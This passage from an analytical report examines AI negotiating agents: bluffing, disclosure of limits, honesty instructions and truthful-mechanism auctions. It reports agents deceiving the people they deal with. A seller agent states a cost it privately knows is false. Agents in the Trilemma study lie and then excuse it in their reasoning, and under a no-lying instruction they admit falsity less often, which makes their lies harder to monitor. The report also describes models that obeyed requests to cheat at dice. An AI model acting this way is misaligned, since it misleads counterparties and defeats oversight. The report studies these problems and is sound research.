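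If the detailed figures are right, two trained agents lost less than a trained seller paired with an untrained buyer. In the sealed-bid game, by contrast, a second bluffer increases the loss. Results from a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off can't show which pattern is typical.

The harm came more from the agents' offers than from their words. In one sale of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the agents exchanged pleasantries about a fair price and settled at $5.84. After training, the pleasantries were almost the same, so checking only the opening messages would not have revealed the harm. But the seller asked for $7.00 and the sale closed at $6.50, which left the buyer 33 cents worse off than with no deal.

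The judging model scored the seller's honesty 2 in the first sale and 0 in the second. Since the opening messages were so similar, part of the drop in the score may reflect harder offers rather than more false statements. That matters for any rule against bluffing, because the developer of an agent that simply asks for $7.00 could say that training produced the offer without any intention to mislead.

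In the Yale study, the result depended heavily on the method. The researchers first trained Qwen models to imitate transcripts of another model bargaining with itself. The larger model became a much tougher seller, and its deal rate against GPT-4.1 fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. Sellers trained this way took 51 to 68 per cent of the surplus in the deals they closed.

Toughness on that scale hurts the seller's own principal, though the buyers lost far more. Before training, the seller took 39.4 per cent of the surplus in 97.3 per cent of worthwhile sales, or roughly 38 per cent overall. Even a 68 per cent share is worth about 34 per cent overall if only 49.3 per cent of those sales go through.

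The researchers then applied reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The deal rate rose to 99 per cent, and the seller's share fell back to 40 per cent, almost exactly its starting level. They blame the scoring, which gave an agent zero for the outcome whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, so any profitable sale scored better than holding out. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also gave zero for a failed sale, but their sellers still lost deals, so a penalty for impasse evidently doesn't guarantee that a trained agent will avoid it.

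### Bluffing, stubbornness and incompetence

Suppose the sale of the printer fails after the seller's agent asks for 95. The buyer's agent may have left because it believed the seller couldn't go lower. In that case a bluff caused the loss, and the sale would have gone through if the buyer's agent had known the seller's real limit of 80. But the buyer's agent may have known the limit and left because the seller's agent wouldn't lower its price. Then the cause was a stubborn offer, and more honesty would not have helped. Or the seller's agent may have misread its instructions and refused a price its principal would have welcomed, in which case the cause was incompetence.

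Each cause needs a different comparison. One way to isolate bluffing is to show each agent the other's limit, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did in a quarter of their negotiations. Agents that knew both limits took an average of 3.92 rounds to finish across the five untrained models, compared with 4.00 for agents that knew only their own.

An agent gains nothing by misstating a limit that the other side already knows. So these agents spent most of their haggling time holding out for a better share of a surplus both sides could see, which had little to do with hidden limits. If each round removed a tenth of the value, either group would lose more than a quarter of the surplus. The delay is closer to a war of attrition than to a sale lost through deception, although the agents had no reason to hurry.

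Stubbornness may also be a habit of the model. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators. The people adjusted to the situation and to their opponent, while the models stuck to prices at the extremes of the possible range, whether their bargaining position was strong or weak. Two agents that stick to opposite extremes can fail to reach a deal even if neither intends to deceive the other. Telling them to be truthful would not change this habit, but telling them to concede faster, or setting the price by rule, might.

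Incompetence is easiest to recognise when an agent harms its own principal. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for mid-tier models and zero for the most capable ones. Every model could bluff, so a difference this large points to the weaker models' lack of skill.

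Failed deals can have the same cause. In Zhu and colleagues' tournament, deal rates ran from 78.9 to 96.5 per cent. ERNIE 4.5 had the lowest rate and was also the most likely to accept terms worse than walking away. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the second-lowest rate, got only 12 per cent of its calculations right, against 100 per cent for GPT-5.2. Agents that can't work out what an offer is worth will refuse some good offers and accept some bad ones, even when the other side is truthful.

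In a further test by Zhu and colleagues, two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer with several issues, first on their own and then with software that tracked the other side's preferences and planned each round. With the software, Claude Opus 4.5's joint score rose from 80 to 90 per cent of the maximum and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 75 to 86, while GPT-5, which had started at 96 per cent, gained almost nothing. Pairs of business students averaged 87 per cent. The software did not require honesty, so the two weaker models had been losing at least a tenth of the possible value to poor planning, and an honesty rule alone might not have recovered it.

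## Experiments that vary what AI agents disclose

The most direct way to test a mutual honesty regime is to tell both agents to be truthful, but an agent may ignore that instruction. Some researchers instead put one side's true values into the other side's prompt. This imposed disclosure works whether or not the agents are honest, but it reveals more than the regime would, because the regime would let agents keep their limits private. A verified claim reveals less. For example, a trusted third party could confirm that some price for the printer suits both principals without revealing that their limits are 80 and 100.

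### Truthful instructions and missed trades

Li and colleagues tested the effect of instructions about honesty. Agents from two model families negotiated each of 40 job offers and supply contracts four times, for 160 negotiations in all. The two models negotiated in both role assignments, and in each assignment they negotiated once with instructions to be truthful and once with permission to misrepresent.

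The agents reached a deal 96.2 per cent of the time, after about six turns on average. Only 0.7 per cent of these deals, or one in 154, lay on the Pareto frontier, and the average deal left 20.5 per cent of the possible joint value unclaimed. Choosing at random among the packages acceptable to both sides would have left 24.1 per cent unclaimed, so negotiating recovered only 3.6 percentage points.

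The loss was 19.5 per cent under truthful instructions and 21.6 per cent when agents could misrepresent. The 95 per cent interval for this 2.1-point gap runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, so truthful instructions may have made no difference. Even if they reduced the loss by 4.8 points, most of it would remain.

Li and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents lied, so this doesn't show that lying is harmless. Some agents that were allowed to misrepresent may never have done so, and some that were told to be truthful may have misstated their priorities anyway. If the two groups behaved much alike, the gap between them understates what real honesty would save.

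Still, agents evidently lose a lot of value for other reasons. On the compatible issue, where both sides wanted the same settlement, they failed to choose that settlement in 76.6 per cent of deals, about as often as if they had picked acceptable packages at random.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports a similar shortfall in a simpler trade over two goods, where each side values a different good twice as much as the other. Splitting both goods evenly yields 75 per cent of the maximum combined value. Two small Llama models that negotiated freely averaged 75 and 76 per cent in the deals they reached. A fixed format for offers raised the averages to between 76 and 84 per cent, without giving either agent information about the other's values.

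### Agents that project their own priorities

Li and colleagues suspected that agents assume their partners share their priorities. To test this, they gave finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part in the negotiation and asked it to infer one negotiator's priorities. They also gave the model a points table for its own interests, which either matched that negotiator's priorities or reversed them.

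The model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6 per cent of the time when its own table matched and 51.6 per cent when it didn't. The transcripts were identical, so the 15-point gap must come from the model's own interests. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior didn't change it at all.

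Projection can block a trade without any deception. In the delivery and payment example, a customer that cares most about delivery may assume that the supplier does too. It then sees a conflict over delivery and proposes meeting halfway on both terms, which yields a total of 100 instead of a possible 140.

Projection probably doesn't explain why the model often missed the compatible issue, however. The model spotted that issue 34.1 per cent of the time with a matching table and 35.3 per cent with a reversed one. An agent that assumed its partner wanted the same settlement would have found the issue easily. The agents may project how much an issue matters while still assuming that the two sides want opposite things, an assumption human negotiators often make too.

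The evidence that projection causes the lost value is also indirect. Pairs that understood each other better than the median lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value, compared with 21.3 per cent for the rest. Li and colleagues measured this understanding after the negotiations, and a single model answered all the test questions.

An honest partner helps an agent only if the agent asks what the partner wants and uses the answer. The agents in this experiment had little sense of when to ask, because they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. They rated their confidence at 0.54 on average when they had correctly identified the partner's top priority and 0.52 when they hadn't. They followed the conversation fairly well, though. An agent correctly predicted what its partner believed about it 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was true only 51.2 per cent of the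 time.

### Revealing what the other side values

If agents are bad at inferring the other side's priorities, telling them those priorities should help. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models in three kinds of market, usually pairing a model with copies of itself. In one market, two agents exchanged goods in up to eight messages. The researchers told each agent both inventories and its own values for the goods. Depending on the condition, they also told it the other side's exact values, only how the other side ranked the goods, or neither.

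The table compares the last two conditions and includes results from an auction in which the rankings showed the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs.

| Market | Model | Gains realised with rankings | Gains realised with exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange of goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Exchange of goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
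| Exchange of goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the exchange of goods, the two models in the table that did worse with exact values had already found nearly all the available gains with rankings alone. The two that did better with exact values had missed more than a quarter of those gains when they used only rankings.

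An example constructed the same way shows how extra information can destroy value. One office has three boxes of paper and one of toner, and values each box of paper at 10 and each box of toner at 90. A second office has one box of paper and three of toner, and values each box of paper at 60 and each box of toner at 40. If the first office trades its three boxes of paper for the second's three boxes of toner, the first gains 240 and the second gains 60, for a total of 300.

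If the second office's agent learns the first office's exact values, it can ask for all three boxes of paper in return for one box of toner, knowing that the first office would still gain 60. The second office's gain rises to 140, but the total falls to 200. If the agent knew only that the first office preferred toner, this demand would be risky, because an office that valued paper at 45 a box and toner at 55 would lose 80 by accepting.

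Erdogan and colleagues call such a counteroffer extractive, because it raises the proposer's gain while lowering both the other side's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had more opportunity to make these counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 per negotiation when it knew rankings and 1.50 when it knew exact values. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 per cent of the maximum total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5 per cent. GPT-6 Luna also made more extractive counteroffers when it knew the exact values, but it found enough better trades to gain overall.

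Exact values become more useful as the trade grows more complicated. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values raised the realised gains of nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's gains, for example, rose from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent. The tenth model, GPT-6 Sol, did about equally well with or without exact values.

Agents can also learn a lot by talking. When GPT-5.1 agents started with no information about each other's values, extending the conversation from two messages to twelve raised their gains by 30.6 percentage points. When they already knew the exact values, the longer conversation added only 2.8 points.

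Whether an informed opponent will exploit a disclosed priority also depends on the model. In the car negotiations of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, telling both agents how the other side ranked its priorities raised the joint score from 1.096 to 1.148, where 2 would mean that both sides got their ideal deal. When only the seller's agent had this information, the seller's score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The seller's agent, a Qwen3 model, used the information to please the buyer. Similarly, all 13 models in *TERMS-Bench* captured less surplus when informative cues were present. GPT-6 Sol's counteroffers suggest that principals shouldn't count on newer models to be so accommodating.

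### Giving the values to a mediator

Agents might avoid extractive demands if only a mediator saw the exact values. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models. A third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade, and each agent privately accepted or refused it. With exact values, the mediator came close to the maximum gain. With less information, it did worse than agents that negotiated directly, because it had to propose a trade without asking either agent anything.

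The researchers gave the mediator correct values. Real principals would have to report their own values and could gain by misreporting them, as the supplier did when a neutral program divided delivery and payment.

Another risk of disclosing a limit is that the other principal will use it in a later deal. Secure hardware could reduce this risk. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes a proposal in which an inventor's agent and an investor's agent negotiate inside a sealed part of a computer. The program releases any agreement they reach, but if they don't agree, it deletes its record of the talks without releasing a transcript. The opposing agent can still use what it learns during the negotiation, so this protects a principal's secrets better than its share of the surplus.

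### Exact limits in a single sale

In one of Erdogan and colleagues' sale negotiations, a seller's false claim about its cost ended in an impasse. The Claude Sonnet 5 seller had a cost of 22.4 and the GPT-5.1 buyer had a value of 26.6, and each knew only its own figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller noted a profit of 2.6 in its private reasoning but told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer concluded that the cost was probably above 25 and made a final offer of 26. The seller refused, again claiming that the price was below its cost, and they lost a surplus of 4.2.

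The buyer's final offer would have given the seller 3.6, so the seller's agent should have accepted it. The sale failed because the agent kept to its false limit, not because the buyer believed the bluff.

The main bargaining experiment used 15 pairs of costs and values in which a deal was always possible. Some agents learned the other side's exact limit, while others learned only that a verifier had confirmed a profitable price existed. Either message would remove doubt about whether a deal was possible, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem depends on that doubt.

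With four messages allowed, disclosing exact limits raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70 to 93.3 per cent. But the average score for how evenly its completed deals split the surplus fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With six messages, Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent and its score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. A deal scores 0.17 if one side takes about 96 per cent of the surplus.

An agent that moves first and knows the exact limits can work out how little it can offer. When only two messages were allowed, GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first took 97.3 per cent of the surplus with exact limits and 68.8 per cent with the verifier's message. An agent that knows only that a deal is possible can't calculate the most extreme acceptable price, so it might lose the sale by asking for nearly everything. This helps explain why GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.7 scored better overall with the verifier's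 message when six messages were allowed. The other seven models did better with exact limits.

A principal that is equally likely to move first or second might still prefer exact limits, because the lopsided prices don't reduce the total surplus. With Grok 4.7, it would expect half the surplus in every sale, compared with half the surplus in 80 per cent of sales under the verifier's message, assuming the missed deals were typical in size. A principal that usually moves second would have good reason to object.

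The verifier's message is also less useful when the surplus is small, because the agents still have to find a price within a narrow range. When different models bargained over small surpluses, disclosing exact limits raised the overall score for all six pairings, by 7.7 to 77.7 points out of 100.

### Sealed prices with nothing to hide

Exact information reduced gains the most in the auctions. Three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price, without messages or a second attempt. The auction matched the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least the ask. Revealing every buyer's exact value and every seller's exact cost lowered the gains of nine out of ten models, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 lost about a third of theirs.

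The agents' bids and asks still formed pairs that could have produced more than 99 per cent of the available gains, but many buyers bid less than the sellers asked. In the printer sale, a seller's agent that knows the buyer's value is 100 might ask 97, while a buyer's agent that knows the seller's cost is 80 might bid 83. The sale then fails, even though both agents know it would benefit them.

When both limits are known, neither offer is a bluff, but the agents lost more surplus than with rankings alone because they competed harder over how to divide it. The losses were largest where each deal had a wide margin, which gave the agents more to fight over. In narrow markets, exact values helped several models complete more deals.

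These results support the earlier point that an honesty rule also needs a way to set the price. The size of the losses is less certain, because Erdogan and colleagues used 30 auction markets and their confidence intervals don't account for how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same market.

### Two agents that want the same task

An agent may have to keep a secret even when doing so makes agreement harder. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) placed agents in a simulated company where four employees had to divide two tasks. Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to take different tasks, but both privately refused to work with Bob because he had harassed them. Bob could work on only one of the tasks, so both women's agents had a reason to claim the other one, and another agent kept asking them why they wanted it.

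Each agent could give a false or misleading reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or concede and take the task with Bob. The main experiment used seven open-weight models, whose written reasoning the researchers could read. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed. In 37 of the 54 failures, both agents had claimed the same task.

Of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob, 41 made false claims and another 66 gave a misleading reason based on true facts. For example, an agent would say that Alice was well suited to a task she had privately said she was unprepared for. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the claim was false before making it. In most of those 20, it then excused the claim in the same reasoning.

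It isn't clear that the deception caused the failures, because two agents that openly refused to work with Bob, without giving a reason, would have reached the same deadlock. Some of the failures may also not be impasses in this report's sense, since Alice and Carol might really have preferred an unfinished task to working with Bob. Taraz and colleagues didn't assign values to the outcomes, so their results don't show which one the agents preferred.

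The experiment gives clearer evidence about the effect of instructions. When prompts didn't mention confidentiality, 71 per cent of agents revealed the wish to avoid Bob. An ordinary confidentiality instruction reduced this to 29 per cent and a strict one to 1 per cent. The share of agents that avoided deception altogether fell from 38 per cent to about 20 per cent with either instruction. A principal that tells its agent to keep a reservation price secret may therefore get fewer leaks but more false claims, although this experiment didn't involve prices.

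Telling agents never to lie had almost no effect on how often they were deceptive. Taraz and colleagues added that instruction to the strict confidentiality prompt for five models and compared two groups of 100 agents. With the instruction, 28 agents made false claims, down from 30, and 38 gave misleading reasons, up from 34. Fewer agents admitted in their reasoning that a claim was false, which would make the lies harder for a monitor to detect. If the agents in Li and colleagues' negotiations responded the same way, the instruction to be truthful may have changed little about what they said.

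An agent's honesty in one situation may not predict its honesty in another. Eleven of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. In a variation that gave Alice's agent a movable appointment at the same time as Bob's meeting, the same model used the appointment as an excuse in eight of ten runs, presenting it as fixed. That variation had the stricter confidentiality prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

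### Rules that make the truth pay

If instructions are unreliable, a market can use rules under which an agent gains nothing by lying. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* tested the same two Llama models in a sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In its standard example, three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90. The bidder who values it at 90 wins and pays 65, and no other bid would give it a better result.

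In 30 auctions per model, the right bidder always won. The winner bid its true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one with Llama 3.1 8B, whose winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. These misreports did no harm in this example because any bid above 65 wins at the same price. But if the rival's value had been 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 10 more than its price, a weakness that can't be seen by looking only at who wins.

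How clearly the rules are presented also matters. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) deliberately chose four weaker models that still made mistakes. In the same kind of auction, with values from 0 to 49, the models underbid by 0.5 to 5.3 on average. When the auction raised the price step by step and asked each agent whether to stay in, the average error fell to between 0.1 and 1.2.

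Zhu, Shah and Parkes also had agents rank schools under a rule that makes honest rankings safe. Explaining to the agents why honest rankings were safe cut the average error from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Prompts that asked agents to think about what others believed made their choices worse overall. The stronger models tested were already close to truthful, so such explanations may mainly help cheaper agents.

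*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that AI agents misreported extensively under matching rules that let them gain by it. Rules that reward truth worked even better on them than on people, although some models were exceptions.

These rules don't transfer directly to the sale of one printer, because a lone buyer and seller have no rival bids to set the price. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit still applies to them.

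## What people ask their negotiating agents to do

In most experiments with AI agents, researchers write the instructions, including any that permit or forbid misrepresentation. Outside the laboratory, the principal decides what to ask for. When no rule binds either side, a self-interested principal has, in theory, a reason to want an agent that bluffs, but many people dislike lying and might not ask for one. They might also ask indirectly, by telling the agent to get the best price without saying how.

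### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the form of the request matters. Participants watched ten die rolls in private and reported the results, earning one cent per point reported. An honest person would average 35 cents, while someone who always reported a 6 would get 60.

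One group reported their die rolls themselves, and the others instructed a program to do it. Some wrote out what the program should report for each possible roll. Others trained it by choosing one of three sets of example reports: one with only honest reports, one with some inflated reports and one with only 6s. The last group set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

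| How people made their reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reporting the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Writing a rule for each roll | 75% |
| Choosing training examples | 50% |
| Setting a goal on a dial | 15% |

In a second experiment, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that people find it morally harder to order a lie explicitly than to give a vague command and let the machine work out how to cheat. "Get me the best price you can" is vague in the same way, though it doesn't make the principal choose between accuracy and profit, as the dial did.

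People usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language, so the researchers also asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. The people who wrote the instructions said about a quarter of them asked for some cheating, while independent readers put the figure at 40 per cent. People didn't ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a second task, about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked machines to cheat slightly more. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

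The agents differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models released in 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 per cent of these requests in the dice task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Developers have since replaced those models, so their rates are out of date, but the human rate is still relevant because a principal who replaces an employee with software loses someone who might have refused to lie.

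Köbis and colleagues tried several warnings to stop the models from cheating. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the principal's instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well. Taraz and colleagues later found that telling newer agents never to lie barely reduced their deception. A ban for negotiating agents might therefore need to name the forbidden act, such as misstating the principal's limit. Even a specific ban might fail in a long conversation, where an agent can mislead in many ways without naming a figure.

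In a supplementary study, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Publishing agents' honesty records might therefore help bluffing agents find customers, at least until the other side began to avoid them.

### What a dice game leaves out

The dice task measures whether people will have a machine lie for money. It can't show what happens when two machines lie to each other, because it has no second party to disbelieve the report, lie in return or walk away. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks have no social component.

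It's also hard to say whether people would ask for bluffing more or less often than for cheating at dice. A false limit can lose the sale, whereas a false die report was always profitable. But many people regard a false limit as normal bargaining, and Carson argues that it typically isn't a lie. Principals may also feel justified in bluffing if they expect the other agent to bluff, a motive that nobody has when reporting a die roll.

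### Earlier experiments with an opponent

Before language models could negotiate, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch studied people who programmed simple agents to deal with others. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents* (2018), people made fairer offers through an agent than directly. People without an agent were also fairer when they had to plan their decisions in advance, which suggests that planning caused the effect. People acting through agents were less likely to reach agreement with an unfair opponent, so a principal's sense of fairness can also cause an impasse.

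In *Welcome to the Real World* (2018), Johnathan Mell, Gratch and colleagues found that this fairness was fragile. Negotiating against tough automated opponents made people more willing to endorse deception and other hardball tactics. The result resembles the laboratory finding that people lie more to partners who have betrayed them. It also suggests how bluffing could spread, since a principal whose first agent does badly against a bluffer may tell the next one to bluff, even against opponents who would have been honest.

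By 2022, Gratch and Nathanael Fast were arguing in *The power to harm* that people may be less ethical, and more willing to deceive, when they act through AI assistants. The earlier fairness result may have depended on the kind of agent. People who fill in an agent's offers in advance have to decide how generous each one should be, but they can leave that decision to a language model when they write it a paragraph of instructions.

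### Playbooks for a used car

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for language-model agents that bargained over a 2020 Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a sale created a $4,000 surplus. Each participant wrote one "strategic playbook" for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The agents then negotiated with those of other participants. A participant's bonus was their average surplus from the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone whose agents always got half the surplus earned $2.

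All participants had the same goal, but the results varied at least as much as in negotiations between people. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation, and numerical summaries of their prompts explained 63 per cent. Participants' personalities affected how their agents behaved, although the agents had no information about the people they represented. Some people were also better at getting an agent to pursue their aims, a skill that Imas and colleagues call machine fluency.

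Even splits apparently became rarer. According to *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, eLLMo's summary of the study, about 35 per cent of deals between people divided the surplus equally, compared with about 14 per cent of deals between agents. eLLMo sells simulated customers and uses the study to promote them, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If they are right, they conflict with de Melo and colleagues' finding, perhaps because participants in the car sale were paid only for surplus and wrote strategies instead of choosing offers.

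The payment also limits what we can learn about honesty from the playbooks. Someone who wrote "be firm about a limit of $21,000" may have been following the experimenters' goal rather than a personal preference for bluffing. The experimenters also gave participants examples of good and bad playbooks. According to notes on a talk about *Agentic Interactions*, the bad prompts set strict boundaries, such as a minimum or maximum price, while the good ones gave a rich set of instructions. Seeing such examples might have changed the prompts people wrote.

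The employees in Project Deal had a freer choice because they were trading their own belongings. But a request for a tough or friendly agent doesn't show whether the person wants the agent to bluff.

### Agents that don't know what their principals want

A principal might ask for complete honesty and still get false statements, because the agent misunderstands what the principal values. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured such misunderstandings. Employees in six offices each offered a book, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade with the others' agents. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on which of two books was better in 61 per cent of pairs. Random guesses would agree in 50 per cent.

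Anthropic considers that a surprisingly good result for such a short conversation. It also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about their principals, and less because of how they traded.

A similar error rate would badly weaken an honesty rule for priorities. Suppose the customer's and supplier's agents each have a 61 per cent chance of being right about whether delivery or payment matters more to their principal. Each honestly marks the term it believes is more important, and a coin toss decides both terms if they mark the same one. The average total is then 108.8 points, compared with 140 if both agents knew their principals' priorities and 100 if they met halfway on both terms. The agents would recover less than a quarter of the 40 points lost by meeting halfway. A company can state its delivery needs more exactly than a person can describe their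 taste in books, so commercial agents may make far fewer errors.

Anthropic also reran the book market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. But in the car sale, better models made little difference. These findings may be compatible, because Anthropic chose the instructions in its reruns, while hundreds of people with different skills and personalities wrote the playbooks for the car sale.

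### Whether principals would accept a rule for both agents

Neither the dice experiments nor the car sale let two principals bind both their agents to honesty. Sopher and Sopher's partnership protocol is closer, since it needed both sides' consent, but its participants bargained for themselves. *AI Mediators* (2026) proposes mediators that would steer principals towards agent designs with better results for everyone. It illustrates the idea with stylised examples and data on how agents interact, which can't establish what real principals would agree to.

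Who would want an enforced honesty rule depends partly on how many people already ask their agents to be honest. Suppose the honesty rates from the dice experiments applied in the printer market, and bluffing agents could tell when they faced an honest one. Based on the sealed-bid game's averages for honest and bluffing agents, every principal would then gain an average of 5 per meeting under the rule.

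| Share of principals who ask for honesty | Average gain of a bluffer without the rule | Average gain of an honest principal without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| 50% | 5.44 | 3.61 |
| 15% | 4.59 | 2.64 |

The honest principals would want the rule in all three markets. The bluffers would accept it only in the last one, where so many others bluff that they rarely meet an honest agent. Most people who wrote plain-language instructions for the dice task told their agents to be honest. If most people instruct their negotiating agents the same way, a minority of bluffers would have a reason to block the rule.

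People may not judge an honesty rule by its average gain. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained with different kinds of AI help. They preferred an AI that advised them, although groups gained the most when an AI was available to negotiate for them. Some people might similarly turn down a profitable honesty rule to keep control of what their agent says.

### How developers want agents to treat the other side

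A developer can also set limits that apply whatever a principal asks for. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the model's intended character and behaviour. One of its examples is negotiation, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Liu derives a similar combination of loyalty and candour from the law of agency. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest honesty score of the five models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery sales, so the stated aim does not reliably predict how the model negotiates.

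If it worked, a developer's rule against bluffing would make both agents honest only when both principals used models bound by similar rules. Otherwise one agent could still bluff, and principals who noticed that they got worse deals with an honest agent might switch to a model that could bluff.

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while respecting the other side. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) and *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, both recount the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment. According to these sources, the company was working on "negotiation norms" for dealings between models and considering how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of another agent.

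An agent that believes every claim invites bluffing, but if it believes none, it will miss trades that depend on honest information. A lawyer's loyalty to a client is a useful comparison for an AI agent's, but lawyers face professional discipline if they break the rules, and an AI agent needs some other form of enforcement.

One person also suggested having the user sign a document confirming the agent's task and rules. If the document required users to authorise false statements explicitly, it would resemble the dice condition in which people had to write out each lie, and fewer users might ask for bluffing than under a vague instruction to get the best price. An auditor could also compare the limit in the signed document with the agent's messages, although the user could still write in a false limit.
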